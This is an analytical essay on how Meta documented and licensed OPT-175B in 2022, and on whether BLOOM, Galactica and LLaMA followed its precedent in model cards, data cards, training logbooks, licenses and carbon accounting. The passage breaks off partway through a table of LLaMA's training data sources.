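# OPT-175B's release documentation as a precedent for BLOOM, Galactica and Llama

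## What Meta published with OPT-175B in May 2022

OPT-175B is a large language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write, translate and answer questions. Meta AI, the research arm of Facebook's parent company, released it on 3 May 2022 with a paper, two standard disclosure documents, the engineers' training notes, the code and a license. The name stands for Open Pre-trained Transformer, and the model has 175 billion parameters, as many as GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Meta's researchers set out to replicate. Within fifteen months, the research workshop BigScience released BLOOM, and Meta released Galactica, LLaMA and Llama 2. Each came with some of the same parts, so OPT may have been a precedent for them.

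In early 2022 a paying customer could send text to GPT-3 and get text back, but only OpenAI and Microsoft could look inside the model. The verdict in Tech Policy Press' *In the name of openness*, a commentary from May 2022, was "application open but research closed". Other models of more than 100 billion parameters were no easier to study. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, the paper that accompanied the release, wrote that their developers kept all of them in-house or sold access through paid interfaces. The exceptions were smaller or of another kind. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had released a dense model of 20 billion parameters in February. Meta had released dense models of up to 13 billion, and sparse ones of up to 1.1 trillion. (A dense model uses all its parameters on every word and a sparse one only some of them, so the two counts do not compare.)

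A model's *weights* are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone with a copy can run and modify the model. In an *open-weight release*, outsiders can download the weights, even if the license restricts their use. *Gated access* means the developer gives the weights only to applicants it approves. A *model card* is a short standard document on a model's intended uses, evaluations and limitations. A *data card*, or datasheet, is a standard set of answers about a training dataset's sources, collection and uses. A *logbook* contains dated notes by the engineers running a training job, including its failures, restarts and changes of settings.

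### The weights and who could have them

Meta required an application only for the 175-billion-parameter model. According to Meta AI's 3 May announcement, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), anyone could immediately download seven smaller models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. A 66-billion-parameter version followed, also without an application, according to Weights & Biases' *Meta AI's OPT-66B Is Finally Available*. Meta had trained the smaller models on the same data with similar settings so that researchers could study the effect of scale alone. The same license covered all sizes, so people who downloaded the smaller models had no more right to build products on them than approved laboratories had with the largest one.

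Meta offered OPT-175B to academic researchers, people in government and civil society, and industry research labs. It gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, had an email address matching a university or industry lab, and described their intended research in detail. Meta checked each form by hand before sending a download link. According to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022), more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had requested the model by 26 July, and Meta had approved 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industry labs.

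These figures don't establish an acceptance rate of 15 percent, because the requests came from individuals as well as institutions, the approvals were counted by entity, and Meta was still working through the queue. The criteria are more informative. An employee of a small advocacy group with no publications was eligible under the announcement but had low priority in practice.

The requests also did not match the stated purpose very closely. Zhang and colleagues wrote in the model card that the release was for research into language models, especially "Responsible AI". The eleven examples of requested uses that Meta AI listed in July include protein design, quantum physics, compression algorithms and translation for languages with little written text. Most of these are applications of a language model, not studies of its faults. Meta selected the examples, so they may not be typical.

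Approved applicants still needed the hardware to run OPT-175B. Its weights, stored as 16-bit numbers, took up about 350 gigabytes, and Meta's code needed 16 Nvidia V100 processors to run the model. *GPT-Free*, a news item on the release, repeated a remark that Maarten Sap of the Allen Institute for AI had made to a reporter. He would have loved to use the model, he said, but "few research labs actually have the infrastructure to run this model." Many researchers could therefore use only the smaller models and the documents.

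### The model card and the data card

Both cards are appendices to the paper and follow existing templates. Mitchell and colleagues had proposed the model card in 2018, and the datasheet template is a 2021 version of one by Gebru and colleagues. Meta's model card covers the developer, date, version, license, intended users and limitations in about a page and a half. In it, Zhang and colleagues wrote that OPT-175B was "not released for production use or real-world deployments" and had shortcomings that made it "premature for commercial use". The card is vague about these shortcomings. It mentions problems of bias, safety, repetitiveness and hallucination, and describes the model as "not immune from the plethora of issues" that affect models of its kind. It contains no scores and refers the reader to other sections for the rest.

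The body of the paper reports the scores, some of them unflattering. Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 prompts from the public test set RealToxicityPrompts, had the model continue each one 25 times, and recorded how likely the continuations were to be toxic. OPT-175B had a higher toxicity rate than Google's PaLM and Davinci, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model rates a stereotyped sentence as more likely than its opposite, OPT-175B scored 69.5 and Davinci 67.2, where lower is better. The two scored about the same on StereoSet, another stereotype test. OPT-175B was clearly better at recognizing hate speech. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.667 against Davinci's 0.628 with no examples in the prompt, and its lead was wider with examples.

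Meta's researchers suspected that OPT-175B's toxicity and its skill at detecting toxicity both came from the large share of unmoderated social media text in its training data. They also suspected that OpenAI's interface added safety controls to the original GPT-3. If so, those controls would explain part of the toxicity gap between the two models, but not the gap with PaLM. Meta applied no filtering of its own because it aimed to replicate GPT-3. The model card omits both the suspected causes and the lack of filtering.

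Many people who download OPT see a different model card from Meta's. Hugging Face, which hosts the files, had its own staff write the card on its page for the 66-billion-parameter model, *OPT*. That card refers readers to Meta's official version in the paper's appendix, but it is more concrete in one respect, because it shows examples of the model's output. The model completes "The woman worked as a" with maid and cashier, among other jobs, and the same sentence about a man with school bus driver and bartender.

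The data card has more substance. It names five sources:

- BookCorpus, with more than 10,000 unpublished books
- CC-Stories, a story-like selection from the web archive Common Crawl
- a collection of English news articles from September 2016 to September 2021
- Reddit comment threads
- eight parts of the Pile, a public collection of text

Together these come to 180 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), or 800 gigabytes. The card gives no breakdown by source, so readers cannot tell how much of the text came from Reddit, which Meta's researchers blamed for the model's worst results. Meta did not distribute the assembled dataset, though its components were public.

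Two of the answers contradict each other. The template's "Composition" section includes a question about whether the dataset relates to people, and Zhang and colleagues replied that some documents do, "such as news articles, Wikipedia descriptions, etc." The same question appears under "Collection Process", with permission to skip the rest if the answer is no, and there they answered "No." They then put "N/A" for each of the questions about whether the people concerned were notified, whether they consented, and whether they could withdraw consent. This may have been carelessness with a long form, but it left no information about what say people had over the use of their own words, in a dataset that included many Reddit comments.

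The next question is about any analysis of the dataset's impact on such people. The authors pointed to the toxicity and bias evaluations in the paper and the model card, but the model card contains no such evaluations. Asked whether there were tasks the dataset should not be used for, they wrote "None that we are currently aware of." Elsewhere in the paper, they called for more scrutiny of the training data and warned that some applications might have to avoid the model entirely.

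### The logbook

The logbook was the least conventional item. According to Lockwood, it contains 114 pages of notes by the on-call engineers who kept the job going from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. Lockwood's notes on the run put the share of time spent in productive training at between 52 and 59 percent. Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, described the original plan at a conference workshop in December 2022, which Teague recorded in unofficial minutes (*Has It Trained Yet?*, 2022). A team of five engineers had about 1,000 processors for three months and expected to need 33 days of continuous training. The team lost the first month to about ten false starts.

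Zhang and colleagues reported that hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts and the removal of more than 100 hosts (the server machines that hold the processors) over two months. They estimated that there were another 70 or more automatic restarts. In a manual restart, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, set the faulty ones aside and resumed from the last saved copy of the model.

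The other problem was divergence, in which the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, started to rise instead of falling. The engineers then went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and continued with a lower learning rate, which sets the size of each correction to the weights. Because 16-bit arithmetic rounds very small values to zero, the software multiplies the loss by an adjustable factor to keep the corrections in range. Divergences tended to coincide with a collapse of this factor, so the engineers learned to restart from points where it was still at least 1.0. During the run, they also lowered the cap on the size of corrections from 1.0 to 0.3, tried a simpler training algorithm but switched back when progress stalled, and moved to a newer version of a software library.

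Papers usually leave such things out, and Zhang and colleagues offered a likely reason. To show that a change helped, a researcher has to ablate it, which means repeating the run without the change and comparing the results. At this scale, each repetition could take weeks on a thousand processors. Researchers writing a normal paper must therefore either report decisions they cannot justify or leave them out. In a logbook, a team can record what it did without claiming that each step was right. According to Teague's minutes, the OPT team had no formal process of experiments and settled most decisions by debate.

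The logbook was also useful for carbon accounting. Zhang and colleagues estimated that training OPT-175B emitted 75 tons of carbon, against a published estimate of 500 for GPT-3, and Meta advertised its footprint as one seventh of GPT-3's. They added in a footnote that including ablations, smaller models and downtime roughly doubled their figure. Readers can trace some of that increase to the failures recorded in the logbook.

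According to UC Irvine's *Meta’s Challenge to OpenAI*, Sameer Singh, a language-model researcher at the university, thought the process information in these notes might prove more useful than the model itself and hoped such openness would become the norm. When the AI company Imbue published similarly detailed notes two years later, Latent Space (2024) suggested that nobody had offered that level of detail since OPT. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists an earlier public training log, by BigScience, from 2021.

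### The license and Meta's reasons for it

Meta released OPT under a *non-commercial research license*, which permits use of a model for research and forbids commercial or production use. The license, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB as *OPT-175B License 2022*, grants the right to copy, distribute and modify the model "solely for your non-commercial research purposes". The grant is personal. It ends automatically if the user breaches the terms, and Meta can revoke it at any time by giving notice, without a reason. The restrictions continue to bind the user after the grant ends.

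Meta banned commercial and production use of OPT-175B, along with any use for military purposes, nuclear technology, surveillance or biometric processing. It also banned any use that breaks the law or infringes other people's rights. Because commercial use was already banned, the bans on particular subjects mainly affect research. The surveillance ban covers "any research or development relating to surveillance", so on a plain reading, even an academic measuring how well the model could help a secret police force would breach it. This is odd for a release meant to encourage the study of harms. The restrictions also cover modified versions and "any data produced by the Software", so a company could not lawfully use text that a researcher had generated with OPT.

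Later developers favored the *behavioral-use license*, or RAIL (for Responsible AI License), which is open to all users, including commercial ones, but forbids listed uses and must be passed on with the model. Meta's license also lists forbidden uses, but it permits only research. Anyone who distributes a copy must include the license and a notice of Meta's copyright, but the license does not forbid one researcher from giving the weights to another for research. Restricting access to the largest model therefore depended on Meta's screening.

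Meta explained the arrangement in Section 6 of the paper and in the announcement. Its researchers had followed publication guidelines from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, and governance guidance that NIST, the US standards agency, had issued in March 2022. They wanted to be accountable for how they had developed the model and to spare others the cost and emissions of training it again. By limiting access to researchers, they hoped to direct effort toward measuring the model's limitations "before broader commercial deployment occurs". In the announcement, Meta said more bluntly that the license was meant to "prevent misuse".

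Critics questioned both the restrictions and Meta's reasons for them. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI, called the release a good step for open science and the logbook "unprecedented (to my knowledge)". But he told IEEE Spectrum, in *Meta’s Challenge to OpenAI*, that a model available only on request and only for non-commercial use "falls short of truly open". Singh suspected that the restrictions had "less to do with potential damage than claimed", and that a ban on commercial use might be the only way for a company to justify giving away a model it had paid to build. In the same article, Joelle Pineau, who directed Meta's AI research labs, acknowledged a lot of interest within Meta in using OPT commercially. The license did not prevent this, since it bound only the people who received the model.

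The toxicity results lend some support to Meta's stated reason. They are a good argument against giving the public unfiltered access to the 175-billion-parameter model, but a weaker one for barring a start-up from all use of the 125-million-parameter model, which was under the same license. Singh favored commercial access to at least the smaller models. Caution and self-interest would both have led Meta to the same terms, so the terms don't show which motive was decisive.

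### How to tell influence from sequence

Three tests can help separate what OPT caused from what it only preceded: whether OPT came first, whether the later authors acknowledged it, and whether their projects reused its wording, code or staff.

The order of events can rule out influence but cannot prove it. BigScience cannot have taken the idea of a public training log from OPT if it was already publishing one in 2021. Zhang and colleagues could instead have borrowed the idea from BigScience, since they linked to its logs in their paper. Release dates can mislead, because a model released a few weeks after OPT may reflect decisions its developers made a year earlier.

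The value of an acknowledgement as evidence of precedent depends on what it credits. The OPT paper credits its own sources clearly. Its data card opens with a statement that it follows Gebru and colleagues, and its model card opens with one that it follows Mitchell and colleagues. A later paper that names OPT as the reason for publishing a logbook or choosing a license would be strong evidence, while one that lists OPT in a table of benchmark results shows only that its authors knew of the model. A missing acknowledgement proves little, especially within one company, where a lawyer can copy last year's license without citing it.

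Reuse is therefore often the best evidence of influence, provided that the shared material does not come from a common source. Two model cards with the same headings may both have followed the 2018 template independently. An unusual clause that appears in both releases, such as the ban on research relating to surveillance, would be much harder to attribute to chance, as would shared code from metaseq, which Meta used to train OPT. An author in common is weaker evidence, because it shows how a practice could have spread but not whether it did.

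## BLOOM: public training logs and a license that forbids listed uses

BLOOM is a 176-billion-parameter language model that BigScience, an international research collaboration, released in July 2022. It is almost the same size as OPT-175B, but anyone can download it and businesses may use it. The company Hugging Face and French language-technology researchers founded BigScience in 2021 with a grant of time on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. According to *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), more than 1,200 people from 38 countries eventually registered as participants. BigScience trained the model on text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, whereas OPT's data was mostly English.

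BLOOM came out about two months after OPT with the same main parts: weights, training notes, a model card and a license. But much of this work was public or under way before OPT's release in May 2022.

### Training logs before and after OPT

BigScience automatically copied the raw output of each large run to a website every hour, and its engineers kept notes, which they called chronicles, on what had failed and what they had changed. The BigScience code repository has instructions for following the runs of 13, 104 and 176 billion parameters live. The log of the 104-billion-parameter run, BigScience's *tr8-104B-logs* (2021), begins on 24 September 2021, six weeks before Meta started training OPT-175B. BigScience was still adding to it on 30 November, when Meta's run was well under way.

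These dates show when the data entered the repository, but they don't prove that outsiders could read it then, because the owner of a private repository can make it public later. This doubt matters little, since BLOOM's training was public before OPT came out. On its project page, BigScience (2022) announced that the run had started on 11 March and pointed readers to live charts, intermediate copies of the model, a detailed model card and a Twitter account that followed the training. Meta released OPT 53 days after the run started.

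BigScience was therefore publishing logs first, and Meta may have borrowed the practice. Meta stored its logbook in a folder named "chronicles", the word BigScience's engineers used for the same kind of notes. But "chronicles" is an ordinary word, and Zhang and colleagues linked to BLOOM's charts to credit BigScience's work on open models, not its logs.

Both groups also had an earlier example in EleutherAI. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, described two years of "doing research entirely in public", in which anyone could watch and contribute at every stage. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote the paper, was also a major contributor to BLOOM.

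OPT's logbook was probably the first full set of engineers' notes on a completed run of that size. EleutherAI's co-founder Connor Leahy called it "unprecedented (to my knowledge)", which was wrong as a claim about public training logs in general. BLOOM was less than halfway through training at the time. *Train 8*, the documentation for BigScience's 104-billion-parameter run, describes that run as an experiment that was never meant to be finished. The engineers had made the model's layers unusually wide to find out what would go wrong at that scale. Meta AI claimed a first only for "a language technology system of this size", and *GPT-Free*'s description, "a rare look", fits the dates better than Leahy's.

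BigScience also took the risk of letting people follow BLOOM's training while it could still fail. Meta took no such risk with OPT-175B, since it published the logbook four months after the run had ended, when it knew that the model worked.

ML Engineering's list of public logbooks includes three later ones, for Tsinghua University's GLM-130B (2022), Hugging Face's IDEFICS (2023) and Bloomberg's BloombergGPT (2023). For IDEFICS, Hugging Face more likely followed BigScience's example than OPT-175B's, because it had helped to found BigScience. The developers of the other two could have followed either example, and the dates don't show which.

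### The model card and the training data

BLOOM's model card, like OPT's, is based on the template by Mitchell and colleagues, but BLOOM has a more direct connection to it because Margaret Mitchell was a major contributor to the project. Le Scao and colleagues reported that participants from several working groups wrote the card together, mostly in live discussion, and made similar cards for each saved version of the model. The card covers technical specifications, training, intended and out-of-scope uses, and limitations.

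Meta's model card is an appendix to a paper, while BigScience's is a file in a public repository, where others can propose changes to it. In *Fixed CO2 metadata in README.md*, Croc-Prog-HF proposed changing the card's carbon figure.

BigScience also disclosed more about the people behind its data. Meta had answered "N/A" to the questions about notice and consent. BigScience asked some providers for explicit permission, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, and removed personal details such as social security numbers from a web crawl, the part of the data it considered riskiest for privacy. It could legally and safely redistribute 223 of the 498 component datasets and invited researchers to apply for access to the rest. None of this could have been a response to OPT, because the data had to be ready before training began in March.

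### The license

The license is the only part whose timing allows for influence from OPT. BigScience (2022) dated its behavioral-use license, the BigScience RAIL, 19 May 2022, 16 days after OPT's release. But BigScience credited other sources. The license's preamble names BigScience's ethical charter and BLOOM's model cards, and Le Scao and colleagues traced the idea of restricting behavior to a paper on behavioral-use licensing by Contractor and colleagues. Danish Contractor and Daniel McDuff, who co-wrote that paper, were also BigScience contributors.

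In *Stronger Together*, Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues (2023) explained how BLOOM's charter and model card shaped its license. Participants agreed on the charter by consensus. Its commitment to accessibility led to the right to redistribute the model, and its commitment to responsibility led to the list of forbidden uses. The drafters learned from the model card what BLOOM could do and where it was unreliable. The resulting terms differ from Meta's on almost every point.

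| | OPT-175B license | BigScience RAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the model | Researchers; Meta approves each applicant for the largest size | Anyone |
| Commercial use | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Revocation | Meta can revoke the license at any time, without a reason | The copyright license is perpetual and irrevocable |
| Patents | The license covers copyright only | Users get a patent license, but lose it if they sue claiming that the model infringes a patent |
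| Outputs | Research use only | BigScience claims no rights in them, but the forbidden uses still apply |
| Forbidden uses | Commercial, military, nuclear, surveillance and biometric uses; breaking the law or infringing rights | 13 listed uses |
| Passing the model on | Include the license and a copyright notice | Include the license and bind the next user to the 13 restrictions |

The two lists of forbidden uses have little in common beyond a ban on breaking the law. Meta mostly banned whole fields, and BigScience mostly banned ways of treating people. Its list includes:

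- harming or exploiting minors
- spreading falsehoods or personal information in order to harm someone
- harassment and impersonation
- discrimination
- exploiting the vulnerabilities of a group
- fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights
- publishing generated text without saying that a machine wrote it
- medical advice
- generating information for courts, police, or immigration and asylum authorities

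BLOOM's license would allow an army to translate documents with the model but prohibits a hospital from using it to interpret test results. The license does not include Meta's ban on surveillance research.

Anyone who distributes BLOOM or a derivative of it must pass on the license's use restrictions. BigScience defined distribution to include offering the model over the internet, and derivatives to include other models trained on BLOOM's output to perform like BLOOM. A company that distills BLOOM into a smaller model must therefore impose the 13 restrictions on its own customers, but it can otherwise choose its own terms and charge for the product.

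Some of the restrictions are hard to apply. One covers any use that "has the effect of" harming people based on their known or predicted personal characteristics, so a company could breach it without knowing. The rule about labeling machine-written text applies "in any context", which on a plain reading includes a private email.

Enforcement is a bigger problem. The licensor is "the participants of BigScience", a large, loose group of volunteers, and it is unclear which of them would sue. BigScience also reserved the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but it has no obvious way to restrict a copy on someone else's computer. Pistilli and colleagues left enforcement outside the scope of their paper because the law varies so much. Most licenses depend on a valid copyright claim. In France, a copyright holder must choose between suing for infringement and suing for breach of contract,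 while German courts have been willing to treat a breach of an open-source license as infringement.

Pistilli and colleagues argue that a license can work as a social norm. Software developers broadly understand and respect licenses such as the GPL, which requires people who share modified code to do so on the same terms. They hoped that restrictions passed from user to user would gain the same standing. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the GPL's main duties apply when someone distributes software, which other people can see, while someone who misuses a model on a private server may leave no trace.

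BLOOM's weights are also not open source in the usual sense, because their license forbids certain uses and the Open Source Definition doesn't allow restrictions on fields of use. ScanCode LicenseDB files the license under "Proprietary Free". Le Scao and colleagues described it as a balance between "unrestricted open-access and responsible-use". BigScience released BLOOM's code separately under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license.

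Other projects soon adopted the approach. In 2023, Pistilli and colleagues cited a general version called BigScience OpenRAIL-M, one from SIL AI, and one from BigCode, a project on models that write software. BigCode's license also required anyone sharing the model to include its model card, and anyone sharing a modified version to supply a card of equal or better quality that documented the changes. Meta and BigScience had published model cards voluntarily, but BigCode's license made maintaining them a contractual duty for users who shared the model.

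### What BigScience took from OPT

BigScience used OPT mainly as a baseline for BLOOM, and Le Scao and colleagues ran OPT-175B on the same tests. On SuperGLUE, a set of English-language tasks, OPT generally scored higher when the prompt contained no worked example, and BLOOM matched or beat it when there was one. They also cited OPT, among other work, for the proportions of BLOOM's smaller versions.

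BLOOM's training run had one or two processor failures a week, a few stoppages of five to ten hours, and a single spike in the loss, from which the model recovered quickly. Le Scao and colleagues concluded that "human intervention was less necessary than in comparable projects", and cited OPT, whose training problems Meta had documented.

OPT had more hardware trouble than BLOOM, and the larger size of its run explains only part of the difference. BLOOM trained on 384 processors for 118 days, which at the reported failure rate means 17 to 34 processor failures, or one for every 1,300 to 2,700 processor-days. OPT trained on 992 processors for 63 days, and hardware trouble forced at least 105 restarts, or one for every 600 processor-days. The comparison is rough because a restart is not quite the same as a processor failure.

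The smoother loss owed more to what BigScience had learned from its own failures. Its 104-billion-parameter run had diverged beyond recovery in float16, the 16-bit number format that Meta also used for OPT. For BLOOM, the engineers switched to bfloat16, which has a much wider range, and added a normalization step for stability, although in their tests this step had made the model somewhat worse at tasks given without examples. Le Scao and colleagues later cited OPT as evidence that float16 caused many such instabilities, and acknowledged that bfloat16 might have made the extra step unnecessary. BLOOM had already been training for seven weeks when Meta published that evidence.

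### The carbon figures

Meta's disclosures also let other researchers check its carbon estimate. Such estimates are usually made by multiplying the hours of processor time, the power each processor draws, an overhead factor for cooling and other data-center needs, and the carbon emitted per unit of electricity. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, learned from OPT's developers that Meta's estimate of 75 tons left out the overhead. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on Meta's next general-purpose language models, recomputed the figure, taking the training time from OPT's logs.

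| Estimate for OPT-175B | Energy (MWh) | Overhead factor | Carbon (grams per kWh) | Tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Not stated | None | Not stated | 75 |
| Le Scao and colleagues | 324 | None | 231 | 70 |
| Luccioni and colleagues | 324 | 1.09 | 231 | 76.3 |
| *LLaMA*, OPT's grid | 356 | 1.1 | 231 | 82 |
| *LLaMA*, US average grid | 356 | 1.1 | 385 | 137 |

These numbers are closer than they look. The LLaMA calculation assumes 34 days on 992 processors, or 809,472 processor-hours. At the rated maximum of 400 watts each, that comes to 324 MWh, and at 231 grams per kilowatt-hour it produces 75 tons, which is Meta's figure. A 10 percent overhead raises this to 82 tons, and using the more carbon-intensive average American grid raises it to 137. The 70 tons in the BLOOM paper doesn't match this calculation. Luccioni and colleagues started from the same 70 when they added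 the overhead, and would also have reached 82 if they had started from 75.

All five estimates appear to leave out the time OPT's engineers lost. The run lasted 63 days. Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, gives the total computation as 4.3 × 10²³ operations, which would take 34 days at the processors' reported speed without interruption. If the processors had drawn full power for all 63 days, their emissions on OPT's grid would have been about 139 tons, before overhead. The true figure is lower because idle processors draw less power, but the downtime partly explains why Meta put its full total at about double the 75 tons.

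Training BLOOM used a third more energy than training OPT, 433 MWh against 324, but emitted less, at 25 tons of CO2 equivalent. Its emissions were lower because BigScience trained it in France, where electricity is largely nuclear and emits 57 grams per kilowatt-hour. On the average American grid, which the LLaMA paper assumes for both models, BLOOM would have emitted 183 tons and OPT 137.

BigScience also counted emissions from manufacturing the equipment and from the power the cluster draws when idle, which Meta had not. Le Scao and colleagues first put BLOOM's total at 81 tons. Luccioni and colleagues revised this to 50.5 tons: 24.7 for computation, 14.6 for idle power and 11.2 for manufacture. Only the 24.7 is comparable with Meta's 75. They also found that the final run caused 37 percent of the emissions from all of BigScience's computation. The project's total was therefore 2.7 times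 that of the final run, somewhat more than Meta's factor of two. The abandoned 104-billion-parameter run accounted for 15 tons.

For Meta's later models, *LLaMA* reports emissions of 173 tons of CO2 equivalent for the largest, which has 65 billion parameters, and 1,015 tons for developing the whole family. The second figure assumes that 2,048 processors ran for about five months, but the stated energy use of 2,638 MWh is enough for only four months at the power and overhead used elsewhere in the calculation.

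Estimates become much less reliable when researchers have to guess these inputs. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) applied a general method to many models and estimated BLOOM's footprint at 220 tons, compared with published figures of 50 to 80. The estimate used the wrong location and electricity mix, although BigScience had published the correct ones.

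## Galactica and LLaMA: Meta's next two releases

Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific work, in November 2022, and LLaMA, a family of general-purpose models, in February 2023. Galactica's developers reused OPT's training software but dropped its license and application form. LLaMA's developers brought both back, keeping the license almost word for word, but neither team published a logbook.

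| | OPT-175B | Galactica | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Application for the largest size only | All five sizes open to anyone | Application for all four sizes |
| License | Meta's own non-commercial research license | Standard Creative Commons non-commercial license | OPT's license with one new clause |
| Model card | Appendix to the paper, without scores | Separate file, without scores | Separate file, with scores |
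| Training data | Datasheet, no breakdown by source | Table with token counts | Table with percentages |
| Logbook | 114 pages | None | None |
| Training code | metaseq, published | metaseq | Not published |
| Public demo by Meta | None | Open for three days | None |

### What Galactica took from OPT

Papers with Code, a team at Meta AI, built Galactica to help scientists cope with the volume of published research. One preprint server alone received an average of 516 papers a day in May 2022, according to *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022). The team wanted the model to absorb such papers and write literature reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes, and expected it to become "the next interface for how humans access scientific knowledge". They trained it on about four passes through 106 billion tokens of text, 83 percent of it from papers. When they asked for 434 well-known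 equations by name, the largest version got 68.2 percent right, compared with 49.0 percent for GPT-3 and 8.9 percent for OPT-175B.

Taylor and colleagues trained Galactica with metaseq and thanked OPT's Susan Zhang, Stephen Roller and Naman Goyal for the "open LLM training foundation they made possible". They also copied OPT's toxicity test, keeping its 25 continuations per prompt but using half as many prompts. This reuse is much better evidence of influence than the order of the releases. But both teams worked at Meta, so the Galactica team could have used metaseq even if the company had never published it.

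Galactica's release terms took little from OPT's. Anyone could install a small software package and load any of the five sizes, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters, without applying to Meta. At launch, The Decoder's *Galactica is an open source language model for scientific progress* described all five as freely available. Taylor and colleagues had kept the largest model small enough to run on a single server of Nvidia A100 processors so that more people could use it.

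Meta released the weights under CC BY-NC 4.0, a standard Creative Commons license that forbids commercial use. Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of software projects, lists the code under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. CC BY-NC permits any non-commercial purpose, not just research, and has none of OPT's bans on military, surveillance or biometric uses. Meta also gave up the power to revoke the license at will.

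Galactica's test results may have made the team more comfortable with looser terms. The model had a much lower toxicity rate than OPT-175B and a better score on the stereotype test CrowS-Pairs, 60.5 against 69.5. Taylor and colleagues attributed OPT's worse result to its Reddit data. They did not give the test results as a reason for the license.

The model card, reproduced in Hugging Face's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, follows the same template as OPT's but is more direct about the model's main fault. According to the card, Galactica is "often prone to hallucination", and training on good academic text does not prevent this, especially for less popular and less cited concepts. The paper's data table gives the number of documents and tokens for each kind of source. The release has no logbook, though the paper's acknowledgements allude to hardware failures by thanking "the GPU nodes that didn't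 die on us".

### Three days of public use

Meta opened a public demo of Galactica on 15 November 2022 and closed it on 17 November. Users had quickly got it to generate an encyclopedia article on the history of bears in space and references to nonexistent papers, some credited to real scientists. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked it about subjects he knew and got answers that were wrong or biased but sounded authoritative.

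Other critics objected to how Meta had presented the model. Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, complained that Meta had offered Galactica as a source of facts when it behaved like "a fancy version" of an autocomplete game, according to a news report that World Culture Pictorial reposted. Chirag Shah, who studies search technology at the same university, said in an article copied in the AI Incident Database that such systems look magical in demonstrations but in principle cannot work as their promoters advertise. *Why Meta’s latest large language model only survived three days online* (2022) accused Meta of hubris because a large body of research had already described these flaws.

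Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed the users. He wrote on Twitter on 17 November, in a post reproduced by Stuff, that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing" Galactica, and asked whether the critics were happy. He was partly right, because Taylor and colleagues had advised against using Galactica for general knowledge, and writing about bears in space is not a scientific use. But his defense does not cover Black's test, because Black was a scientist asking about his own field, which is what Meta had built the model for.

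Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, was more self-critical in posts on X a year later, in November 2023. He wrote that his team of eight had been overstretched and had released a demo of a base model, one trained only to continue text, without enough checks. The demo had carried four disclaimers about hallucination, but the team had also put its vision for the model on the site, which led people to treat a research demo as a product.

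Meta had therefore warned of the failure in both documents, although less clearly in the paper than in the card. The paper's limitations section has six entries, including a bias toward citing popular papers and the lack of any notion of three-dimensional geometry, but none about false statements. Taylor and colleagues raised that problem under future work, calling a way to verify the model's output "critical for production applications". On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Galactica chose the right answer 26 percent of the time, which the researchers noted was higher than OPT's 21 percent but still low.

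More warnings would probably not have saved the demo. VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* recounts that Meta had advertised the model as able to "summarize academic literature, solve math problems, generate Wiki articles". People usually want an encyclopedia article because they don't know the subject, so they would struggle to follow advice to check it. A model card is more useful to researchers and developers, who can test the model on known cases and add safeguards before anyone else sees the output. Galactica's card sensibly cautioned these readers against "production use without safeguards", but Meta then released the demo to the public with little more than disclaimers.

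*What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, supported Meta's research but called for a fuller assessment of the model before a public demo. That would have been a better remedy than closing the demo, because the weights stayed online. The edit history of Hugging Face's *galactica-6.7b* (2022) shows changes on 17 and 18 November and 6 December. The introduction to an early copy of *galai*, Papers with Code's instructions for the software, said that a demo was available at the project's website. Papers with Code later changed "a demo" to "more information" but still explained how to load all five sizes of the model. Closing the demo stopped casual users, but anyone able to install the package could still use the model.

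### LLaMA's documents

Three months later, Meta released LLaMA with no demo. ChatGPT had appeared two weeks after Galactica and set off a race among large technology companies. *Mark Zuckerberg responds to the ChatGPT A.I. race with a new offering* (Wagner and Bass, 2023) gave this race as the background to the release, called the model open source and quoted Zuckerberg's statement that Meta was "committed to this open model of research". But researchers had to apply for even the smallest version, which had 7 billion parameters, whereas Meta had let anyone download OPT models up to nine times that size.

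Meta AI reused much of its OPT announcement in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023). The sentence on who could have the model lists the same groups in the same order. The only differences are that the LLaMA version adds "on a case-by-case basis" and changes "along with" to "and". Both announcements explain the non-commercial license with the words "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". In both, Meta says that restricted access has kept researchers from understanding how and why such models work, and calls for the entire AI community to develop guidelines together. *Introducing LLaMA* omits the OPT announcement's references to publication guidelines from the Partnership on AI and NIST, and its promise to release "all our notes documenting the development process".

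Meta AI's *LLaMA Model Card* improves on OPT's. It includes results on eight reasoning tests and bias scores in nine categories. LLaMA's score for religious bias (79.0) was much worse than OPT-175B's (68.6). Meta tells developers not to build applications on the model without further evaluating the risks, because it had not been trained with human feedback and could produce offensive or false text. Meta also described a safeguard that OPT had lacked, a filter that kept web pages similar to those Wikipedia cites.

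In place of a data card, the LLaMA paper has a table of sources. According to *LLaMA*, the training text was made up as follows:

| Source | Share of training text | Times repeated in training |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered web pages | 67.0% | 1.10 |
| C4, another selection from Common Crawl | 15.0% | 1.06 |
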